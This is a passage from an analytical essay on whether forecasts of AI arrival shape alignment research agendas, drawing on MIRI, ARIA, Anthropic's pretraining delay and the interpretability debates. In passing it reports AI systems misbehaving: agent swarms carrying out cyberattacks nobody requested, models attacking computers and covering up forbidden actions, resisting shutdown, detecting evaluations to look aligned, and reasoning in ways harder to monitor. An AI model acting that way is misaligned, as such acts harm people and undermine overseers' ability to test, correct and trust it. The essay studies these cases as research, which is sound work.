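Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him as saying the delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. RogerDearnaley commented on the post that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

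In the lead-time model, this delay changes the forecast but barely changes the ranking of agendas. If it moved every possible arrival date back by six weeks, the interpretability method's value on the short forecast would rise from 1.75 to about 1.86, and the theory's from 1.2 to about 1.24. Even these figures overstate the effect, because one company's delay wouldn't slow the others by as much. A delay of this length can help projects that are nearly finished, but a theory that takes twelve years would need a pause of many years. Amodei (2026) also says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back. All three factors fit the methods that companies use now.

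### The theorists' reasons

Researchers who favor slower or more conceptual work rarely justify it by predicting that advanced AI will arrive late. Byrnes and Wentworth, for example, both say most differences in the arrival date matter little to their decisions.

The commenter who thought Hobbhahn had neglected alignment gave another account of agent foundations researchers, writing that they usually have no plan for short timelines because they assume everyone dies in that case. They believe nobody can specify an AI's goals precisely enough to withstand strong optimization, so a capable AI would pursue any slight error to disastrous results. This is one critic's description and may not fit most of them. Someone who does hold that view has no reason to switch to quicker work when their forecast shortens, because they think the quicker work would fail. They plan for later dates because they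 think research could succeed only then.

The table compares the reasons given in these plans, including the two from Byrnes and Wentworth.

| Plan | Date assumed | Agenda favored | Does the choice depend on the date? | Objection to rival agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | AGI plausible by 2030 | Mitigations that fit current AI development | Yes, explicitly | Foundational theory is late and unproven; reverse-engineering from weights won't scale |
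| Bengio and colleagues, on the Scientist AI | Very uncertain, no year given | A guardrail and a new design in parallel | Partly, since uncertainty is the reason for doing both | Current training methods won't scale |
| Hobbhahn | 2027 | Monitoring, containment, testing and security | Yes, explicitly | Solving fundamentals first would take too long |
| Pachocki, for OpenAI | Large advances within a few years; automated researcher targeted for March 2028 | Automated alignment research and empirical testing | Largely | Theory will be late without AI's help; in 2023, human supervision won't scale |
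| Amodei, for Anthropic | A critical period within several years | More time for alignment and security work | Yes, though he also wants to change the date | Safety work of every kind needs more time |
| Byrnes | Probably 5 to 25 years | Safety of brain-like AGI | Hardly | Research on language models addresses the wrong kind of AI |
| Wentworth | Anywhere from 10 to 100 years | Better understanding of problems that many approaches share | Only if AI is very close | Work that addresses no shared problem is probably on the wrong track |

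Among these seven plans, timeline forecasts better explain why some researchers leave theory out than why others take it up. DeepMind's researchers, Hobbhahn and Pachocki all say theory would arrive too late. Byrnes and Wentworth respond that much of the quicker work addresses the wrong problem, rather than that there is plenty of time, as Tomas would. Bengio and colleagues justify their slower project with an argument about scaling and their faster one with an argument about dates. Seven plans are a small sample, and a different choice of theorists might have included someone like Tomas.

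### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A published plan can't show whether the choice of research would have been different without a given reason, because several reasons may each have been enough. Suppose DeepMind's researchers became certain that AGI would not arrive before 2045. They would lose their stated argument for leaving out foundational theory, but they would still doubt that theory is mature enough to help, expect AGI to resemble current systems, and work for a company that has models to make safe this year. They might well publish nearly the same plan without the timelines argument.

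A plan can also match the work its author already does. The first layer of Hobbhahn's plan includes a better understanding of scheming and better evaluations, which are the specialties of Apollo Research, where he works. His post doesn't show whether he works there because he thinks those problems are urgent, or whether they seem urgent to him because he knows them best.

It is unclear whether a company's timeline shapes its research agenda or the reverse. OpenAI already wanted to build an automated alignment researcher in 2023, two years before it announced the March 2028 target. That date is partly a result of the agenda, because OpenAI is trying to build the system it is forecasting. Hobbhahn notes that AI companies have some incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. He still gives their forecasts a lot of weight because they see advances first, and because former employees, such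 as Daniel Kokotajlo, continue to argue for short timelines.

A paper with thirty authors has to state assumptions that all of them can accept. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, while the paper calls a more demanding threshold only plausible by 2030. Legg's forecast might justify a stronger preference for quick work than the paper's does, but a co-author with a median forecast of 2045 could also have agreed that 2030 was plausible.

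Researchers' published reasons for their agendas imply predictions that others can check. Hobbhahn's stated reason, if it is his real one, implies that he will move interpretability and oversight up his list if 2030 arrives without automated researchers. DeepMind's researchers should add foundational theory to their agenda if an early AGI stops being plausible. Byrnes should keep his agenda when his forecast changes and reconsider it if language models lead directly to superintelligence. Most forecasts have shortened since these plans appeared, so the first two predictions are still untested. This change is a better test for theorists, since those who chose slow work only because they expected to have decades should now be moving to something faster.

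## Organizations that changed their forecasts and their research

If an organization chooses its research based on a forecast, the forecast should change before the research does, and the organization should give it as a reason. Three organizations have written enough about their own changes of direction to check this: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the British government's research funding agency ARIA, and Anthropic. Published cases like these probably make forecasts look more influential than they are, because a group that shortened its forecast by ten years and carried on with the same research would have had little reason to write about it.

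### MIRI's research from 2016 to 2020

In May 2016 MIRI described its general research agenda as agnostic about when AI would match people at general reasoning and whether that AI would resemble the machine learning of the time. It then moved three people, half of its team, to the narrower question of how to make AI safe if techniques like those of 2016 did lead to AGI. They started with eight problems. One was to get a system to detect when its training data don't settle a question. If every picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every picture without a tank shows a sunny one, the system should ask a person about a tank in the sun rather than guess. Another was to design systems that carry out a task without optimizing too aggressively for it.

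MIRI moved half its team to the new topics without citing a new forecast. Its view of what kind of AI to expect was one reason, because deep learning had shown that fairly simple methods could be powerful and general. The other was that the new topics would make it easier to work with machine learning researchers.

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to think short timelines more likely. One reason was that more money and talent were going into AI, and companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed to build AGI. Another was the progress of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used fairly general algorithms and a lot of computing power. Within a few months, such systems had gone from losing to the weakest professional players to dominating the best. MIRI concluded that matching people in other domains would take fewer conceptual breakthroughs than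 it had thought.

The shift in MIRI's forecast was modest. Its researchers disagreed with each other, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035. But MIRI wrote that earlier AGI would affect "what research paths are likely to pay out" in time, and would be more likely to share features with existing machine learning. It added that it had already been moving in this direction for various reasons, and that the forecast made it move faster and more confidently.

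MIRI's next steps are harder to reconcile with the idea that short forecasts favor work on current systems. When it scored its 2016 progress in several areas from 1 to 5, it gave itself a 5 for work that included logical uncertainty, the study of how to reason about facts one hasn't had time to work out. The two areas that contained most of the machine learning agenda got 1 and 2, and Soares, who was setting MIRI's strategy, predicted a 1 for both in 2017. He expected fewer public results overall, partly because of how MIRI was dividing its researchers' time. Much of the effort was going into new, exploratory directions that MIRI kept private.

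In 2018 Soares explained that this program attacked the problems MIRI had always worked on, but from new angles. He said that anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's earlier theories of reasoning and decision-making probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. One theme was a search for new low-level foundations for optimization, which doesn't look like a bet that AGI would resemble the machine learning of 2017. The researchers did change their methods to include software and experiments, and MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) made a case for engineers to join, but the goal was still to become less confused about basic concepts.

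The forecast changed first, and MIRI cited it as a reason for the new research, but that research was still foundational. The small size of the change may explain this. If the probability of AGI before 2035 had risen from 30% to 40%, a project that needed until 2035 to finish would have lost a seventh of its expected value, because its chance of finishing in time would have fallen from 70% to 60%. A new idea that seemed slightly more promising than the old ones could make up for that loss.

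MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the program had made limited progress and that the research leadership was looking for more promising paths. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back. A summary by MIRI (2020) quotes Soares as saying the program had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and they gave slow progress as the reason. MIRI was not short of money, since its spending peaked that year at $7.7 million, more than four times its 2016 budget.

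### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI began to move into policy and public communication in 2023, and in 2024 it announced that they would probably take priority over research. In a status update at the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wanted governments to suspend frontier AI research by international agreement.

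Whether research is moving "too slowly" depends on how much work and how much time remain, and both had changed since 2017. In 2017 MIRI thought that a major research effort over several years might be necessary, and perhaps nearly sufficient. The failure of its program was a reason to think the work would take much longer. The time left had also shrunk. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one forecast of 52 years. The releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the staff more pessimistic, although their timelines were already short.

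The lead-time model treats these two changes alike because it depends only on whether the work finishes before AI arrives. Moving the median arrival date from nine years away to eighteen greatly improves the prospects of a theory that needs twelve years, but hardly affects one that needs forty. It is unclear from MIRI's account which of these estimates is closer to what its leaders believed. A colleague who shared their forecast but thought the theory was five years from completion would have had no reason to leave research.

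Two other beliefs favored the change. The public and policymakers had taken arguments about extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI expected, so policy work looked more promising than it had a year earlier. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to think that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting technical alignment. Someone with that view would see little point in giving today's researchers another ten years unless people used the time to develop intelligence enhancement.

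A MIRI employee commenting on the organization's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) assessed its past research without mentioning AI timelines. The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency, and thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. This is one person's opinion, but Soares likewise judged the 2017 program by its results rather than by the time left.

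When its forecasts shortened, MIRI tried to gain more time rather than replace slow research with quick research on current models, as the published plans would suggest. The lead-time model leaves out this option because it takes the arrival date as given. MIRI had already acted on the idea in a small way in 2017, when it kept its new research private partly to avoid bringing AGI closer and leaving less time for alignment.

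### ARIA's change of plan

The original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, from early 2024, was that frontier AI could do valuable work in business and in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies what the AI does. One group of teams would build tools for writing mathematical models and proofs, a second would develop AI systems specialized in using them, and a third would apply the results in areas such as energy grids and supply chains.

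In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second phase of the specialized AI work shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive without its help. He told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they stopped right then, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

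Here the forecast clearly came first, and Dalrymple gave it as the main reason for the change. ARIA had less reason to fund the specialized systems if it expected someone else to build them. Ord had warned about this kind of duplication, and ARIA noticed it before spending the money.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the specialized systems, about 30% of the program's £59 million, to the mathematical toolkit. ARIA had designed the toolkit mainly to give assurance about the control of physical systems, and now also wants it to cover software, hardware and groups of interacting AI agents. In the theoretical part, researchers would develop a common mathematical language in which people and AI could express and combine differential equations, Markov processes, circuit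 diagrams and other kinds of model. Ammann compares the most ambitious form of this work to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases.

ARIA expanded this foundational work because AI was advancing faster. Its reasoning is a version of the hand-off argument, since AI agents that can write long, checkable proofs make formal verification much less work. The need for verification also grows with AI's abilities, because AI now produces more software than people can review. Dalrymple expected frontier companies to train their models on the tools as well, since a model has more trouble cheating a proof checker than a set of tests. A proof has to cover every case, including those no one thought to test.

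But the same forecast also made ARIA want applications sooner. Dalrymple said that shorter timelines to social change meant the program had to have an effect sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems over the internet. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also made cybersecurity the main focus and dropped the planned second phase of funding for cyber-physical applications, although existing projects could run to completion. So in one program a faster forecast led to both more money for abstract mathematics and a preference for applications that show results quickly, a combination that could not have been predicted from the shorter timeline alone.

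ARIA also gave a reason that was only partly about speed. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient, for example by securing software and infrastructure. According to the web page, rapid progress had also disproved the original plan's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. The gatekeeper was the part of the plan most directly aimed at controlling powerful AI. Faster progress therefore strengthened the case for using formal methods to check what AI produces, but ARIA gave up much of its hope that they would become the required way to deploy AI.

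The new plan also relies on other people's alignment research. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, because that affects how much they can help with proofs. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027, so its researchers have less than two years from the revised thesis to lay foundations for others to build on. A mathematical theory of agency that takes twelve years to develop would not fit into such a program, whatever AI timeline its director forecast.

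### Anthropic and the value of extra time

Anthropic delayed its next model, which makes the arrival date of powerful AI something people can try to change. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that what he calls powerful AI would probably arrive if the trends linking computing power to ability held for another year or two. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

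By September Amodei had two reasons to slow down. AI was building its successors faster than before, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. The November delay therefore followed both a shorter forecast and an alignment failure, and Amodei might have acted on either alone.

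He also said he would not have wanted a delay in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to learn from, and he believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This applies Ord's nearsightedness to pauses, since a year is worth more once researchers can observe the kind of system they need to align. How much more depends on the agenda. Someone studying how models deceive their overseers would learn much more in 2027 than in 2023, while someone working through a long sequence of theoretical problems would have gained about as much from a year in 2023. Amodei's judgment about when to slow down depends on the assumption that experiments on current models will produce most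 of the progress.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related projects. If they all stayed for a year, they would add more than 100 person-years of labor, but this would do little for research that has to happen in sequence. So a forecast may change how much a company spends on safety research as well as how it divides the money.

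Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he will extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

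Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a less favorable estimate from the AI Futures Project's model, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while continuing its research, so most of the progress that would have gone into a November model can go into the January one. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as law, he expects those delays to be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions.

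*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. It estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, companies would keep working with their best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

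The lead-time model can show how much such delays affect the choice of agenda. The table shifts every possible arrival date in the short forecast later by the same amount, interpolating between the years for which the forecast gave a probability.

| Delay | Monitoring tools | Interpretability method | Theory of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| 3 days | 1.80 | 1.76 | 1.20 |
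| 126 days | 1.87 | 2.07 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 3.58 | 1.95 |
| 10 years | 2.00 | 5.00 | 8.60 |

A three-day delay changes almost nothing. A delay of 126 days puts interpretability ahead of monitoring, but only because the two were already nearly tied. The two-year delay that Amodei hopes for would double the value of interpretability but still leave theory slightly behind monitoring. Theory comes first only if the delay is longer than about eight years. Amodei's target therefore suits research that takes a few years, which is also the kind that Anthropic does.

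Lifland thinks a much longer slowdown is necessary. He doesn't believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he wants, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. A theory that takes twelve years to develop, if started now, would be ready about a year before that. If the proposal succeeded, Ines, who expects AI in three years, would have nearly as much time as Tomas.

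Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the steps are too small. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he thought 85 km/h was more accurate and that the only safe choice was to stop the car. He assumes that reaching the most dangerous level would take six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic, so the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

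Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Some of his readers doubted that even the six-week delay was real. In the discussion that StanislavKrym started, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished the first stage of training for some models and planned to spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay that its chief executive had announced so publicly. Moving more than 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, so it is better evidence that Anthropic's priorities changed.

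### When several beliefs change together

All three organizations came to think AI would arrive sooner, or was advancing faster, than they had expected, but they responded differently. MIRI looked for new foundations in 2017 and turned to policy after 2023. ARIA expanded its work on mathematics, and Anthropic moved staff to alignment and postponed a training run. ARIA's decision alone shows that forecasts sometimes affect research. But three organizations that chose to explain their decisions are not enough to estimate how much of the field's disagreement comes from different timelines, and it would have been hard to predict from the forecasts how each organization would change its work.

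Even when an organization changes its forecast before its research, the new forecast may not explain the new research, because the same news usually changes other things that could affect the research. The progress that convinced MIRI in 2017 that AGI might come sooner also convinced it that AGI would look more like existing machine learning. GPT-4 shortened timelines and also made politicians more willing to listen. Dalrymple learned from the same models that AI was advancing faster and that frontier companies would build what ARIA had planned to fund.

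A long, agreed delay would separate these causes better, because it would change when superintelligence arrives without revealing much about how AI will work. Suppose governments credibly postponed superintelligence until 2040. If many researchers then moved from monitoring to theory, their short forecasts had been keeping them from it. If they stayed, they probably chose monitoring because of what they think each method can do. Six weeks at one company is much too short for this test.

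## Researchers who share timelines but favor different agendas

If timelines determine which agendas researchers favor, researchers with similar timelines should mostly favor the same kind of work. A stronger test would be to see who changes their work when every forecast moves at once, as it would if a government postponed superintelligence, but no government has done so. Interpretability suits the weaker test because its projects range from tools a company could use next month to a complete explanation of how a neural network works, and because its researchers published conflicting advice in the same week of December 2025.

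### Amodei's two dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035. The diagnostic tool could therefore arrive three to nine years after the systems it is meant to diagnose.

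Amodei wanted more people to work on interpretability, even though it might not be ready before powerful AI arrives. Lead time alone would favor a faster agenda. He said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His dates for powerful AI were at the early end of what he thought possible, so there might be more time. He also thought partial progress would help, since each advance lets people see more of what a model is doing. And he thought both dates could be moved. More researchers could bring the tool forward, and restricting chip exports to China could give the United States a lead of a year or two, some of which it could use for interpretability.

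Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or human-understandable concepts, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more, so this was at most about 3% of them. Despite his short timelines, he favored this research, which he expected to take years, mainly because he thought no other method could show whether a model was deceptive. He thought watching its behavior could never settle the matter, any more than one can identify a terrorist by asking.

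### What the DeepMind team's plan depends on

On December 1, 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a problem whose solution would help AGI go well, such as getting models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. It then recommends picking a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem on today's models, and trying the simplest methods first.

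Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The field had spent enormous effort on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's activity into separate concepts, but this direction worked at least as well. Nanda opened with this case the next day in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk presenting the new approach.

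The DeepMind team had itself spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It made them reproduce a model's activity more accurately, but couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. The team learned more by trying them on practical tasks. For example, its prediction that classifiers built from sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Nanda and colleagues say one of the main reasons for the change was disappointment with the results of ambitious work, their own and other people's. Another is that models now do things worth studying, such as scheming and cheating on tasks, which earlier models did not.

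They also list the beliefs without which their argument would be weaker. One is that their main priority is for AGI to go well. Another is that they want their work to be useful within about ten years, for two reasons. First, they are uncertain about timelines but give enough probability to AGI in two to five years that they particularly value work that would be ready by then, because they think those scenarios are the most important to influence. Second, they believe that research with tight feedback makes faster progress per unit of effort, and that this would hold even if AGI were 20 years away. They think either reason alone justifies some of the approach.

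Few researchers say what they would do if they had a different forecast. If Nanda and colleagues are right about themselves, a 20-year timeline would leave how they work mostly unchanged, though it would probably change what they study. A method that stops a 2025 language model from recognizing tests may be useless on the AI systems of 2045, and they accept that some of their urgency won't appeal to people who are confident in very long timelines. They don't call for an end to reverse-engineering, but they think the next researcher to join the field would do more good on practical problems. They admit they find it hard to tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded.

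### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the goal that Nanda's team had given up. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) presents his personal opinion, not his team's. He gives no date for AGI, but he thinks it will probably look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. He argues that if developers don't know why an alignment method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working. He compares full understanding to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. Full understanding would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behavior, as they do if a model may be scheming.

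Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs good feedback, and claims that ambitious interpretability has it. Researchers can replace a network's real activity with what their explanation predicts and see whether performance drops. They can also test whether a circuit, the small part of a network that they think produces some behavior, is necessary and sufficient for that behavior.

Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known 2022 result, a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads for a simple language task. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had at least 1,536. Gao's group can now explain behavior of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, they trained new models from scratch to be easy to interpret, which Gao accepts makes the comparison harder, though he guesses that the method would extend to existing models. His next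 milestone is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which dates from 2018. Every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

One commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand an AI system, because these systems absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Even answering a single question perfectly would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. Experiments are also hard to interpret because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts compensate. But this commenter liked most of the research Gao describes and thought much of it more likely to carry over to very different AI, so the two might fund nearly the same projects.

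A supporter of Gao's explicitly brought timelines into the argument. Most practical tools find a warning sign inside a model, and training against that sign teaches the model to hide it. The supporter thought full understanding would be harder to evade and could still arrive in time, because promising approaches exist, AGI is plausibly more than a few years away, and AI might do much of the work. The supporter guessed that opponents mostly dispute how promising the approaches are and perhaps also see less advantage in full understanding over practical tools. If so, agreeing on a forecast would not end the dispute.

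### Whether ten years is too short for science

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to the ten-year limit in a comment on the DeepMind team's post. He expects that asking how research will be useful leads people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had developed their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

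These examples show that a ten-year limit can exclude great work. They don't show that following curiosity works better on average, because people remember Newton and Darwin and have forgotten most of the curious people who found nothing. Darwin also had no deadline, and the examples don't help anyone who expects AI in five years unless, as Vladimir_Nesov argued, AI could finish the work. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They accept that the biggest insights may come from undirected research and want part of the field to do it, but think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. They disagree among themselves about how much of the field should do it.

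Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher whose views had influenced the team, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. He listed monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI could do) and several other lines of research that could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had succeeded. Ngo wanted research whose success people could recognize in advance. He considered agent foundations and interpretability to be about the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good. He wasn't sure whether training on human feedback, evaluations or most governance work helps or harms.

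Shah had assumed that someone with these views must think catastrophe likely, and was surprised that Ngo put the chance below 50%. He considered beliefs that could explain why Ngo held both positions, including that timelines are long enough for people to do the necessary science. But Ngo based his argument on what he thinks each kind of research can achieve and whether it could backfire.

Another commenter accepted that timelines are short but drew a different conclusion from the DeepMind team's. The commenter argued that if too little time remains for the real work, researchers should consider moving into activism and policy to gain more time, much as MIRI did. One commenter's skepticism about interpretability is older and has little to do with recent forecasts. It led the commenter to leave interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety.

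### New evidence about neurons

Many researchers gave up on reading networks directly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In April 2025, Amodei described the vast majority of neurons as an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate the mixture. Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons were much easier to understand than people had thought.

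Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers can't yet explain 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and models. In an older image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99% or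 more, without changing the model's size or training data.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. A second Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity. Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), provided independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that it contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker condition than having one job overall, because a neuron could do different jobs in different cases. One of their neurons, for example, adds the name John both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the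 fourth Gospel.

The findings remove a major obstacle to Gao's goal, but knowing what each neuron does is far from enough to predict what a network will do. In a network of a million neurons, Cammarata's 2% to 4% would leave 40,000 to 80,000 cases unexplained, and a model would need only some of them to scheme. The commenter's point about detail also still applies, because the difficulty is in how the parts combine.

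If the neuron results raise someone's estimate of the chance that full understanding is achievable from 10% to 30%, the expected value of the research triples, whatever their timeline forecast. Under the short forecast in the lead-time model, shortening a twelve-year project to four years would increase the expected value only slightly more, by raising the chance of finishing in time from 10% to 35%. Evidence about whether a method works can therefore matter as much as a large change in the time available.

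The same results also help people who want quick applications. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behavior. This fits John Wentworth's claim that progress on an obstacle shared by many approaches also produces early results.

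Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved in the direction the DeepMind team recommends. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued full understanding of neural networks, but has shifted substantially over the past year toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues basic science on how models think and generalize.

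So the team gave full understanding less priority in the same year that it came to look more reachable. Lindsey's reasons concern current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Like Pachocki, he also worries that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues called reading a model's reasoning surprisingly powerful and used it to work out why Gemini sometimes resisted shutdown. If that method weakens, tools that look inside the model become more urgent.

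The interpretability teams at two of the three leading American labs moved toward quicker work as forecasts got shorter, which is what we would expect if shorter timelines lead researchers to favor such work. But the models also became more dangerous and more interesting to study over the same period, and both teams cite this as a reason for the change. Gao, at the third lab, heard the DeepMind team's arguments and drew the opposite conclusion.

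### Two forecasts and two kinds of work

Long timelines favor serial research because they leave time to finish it. Examples include natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism (a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model fully), and enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment.

How much time this requires depends on the agenda. Ege Erdil, who is known for relatively long forecasts, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). A theory project that takes twelve years and starts now would finish at the end of 2038, so on Erdil's forecast it has slightly better than even odds of being ready in time. Under the payoffs in the lead-time model, theory beats monitoring whenever that chance is above about one in six, so someone with his forecast should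 prefer theory. Soares's 25-year lines of research would finish in 2051, which is after Erdil's median but slightly before the late 2050s, when the expert panel's forecast implies even odds.

Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but he and Erdil are closer than their dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. When Patel interviewed them together, they agreed that this was not a huge difference and that the world needs a serious plan either way.

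The table places one researcher or group in each combination of forecast and agenda.

| | Near-term empirical work | Foundational work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI likely within about ten years | Marius Hobbhahn, who plans for 2027 with monitoring, containment and testing | Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations and largely agrees with a forecast of AGI around 2027 |
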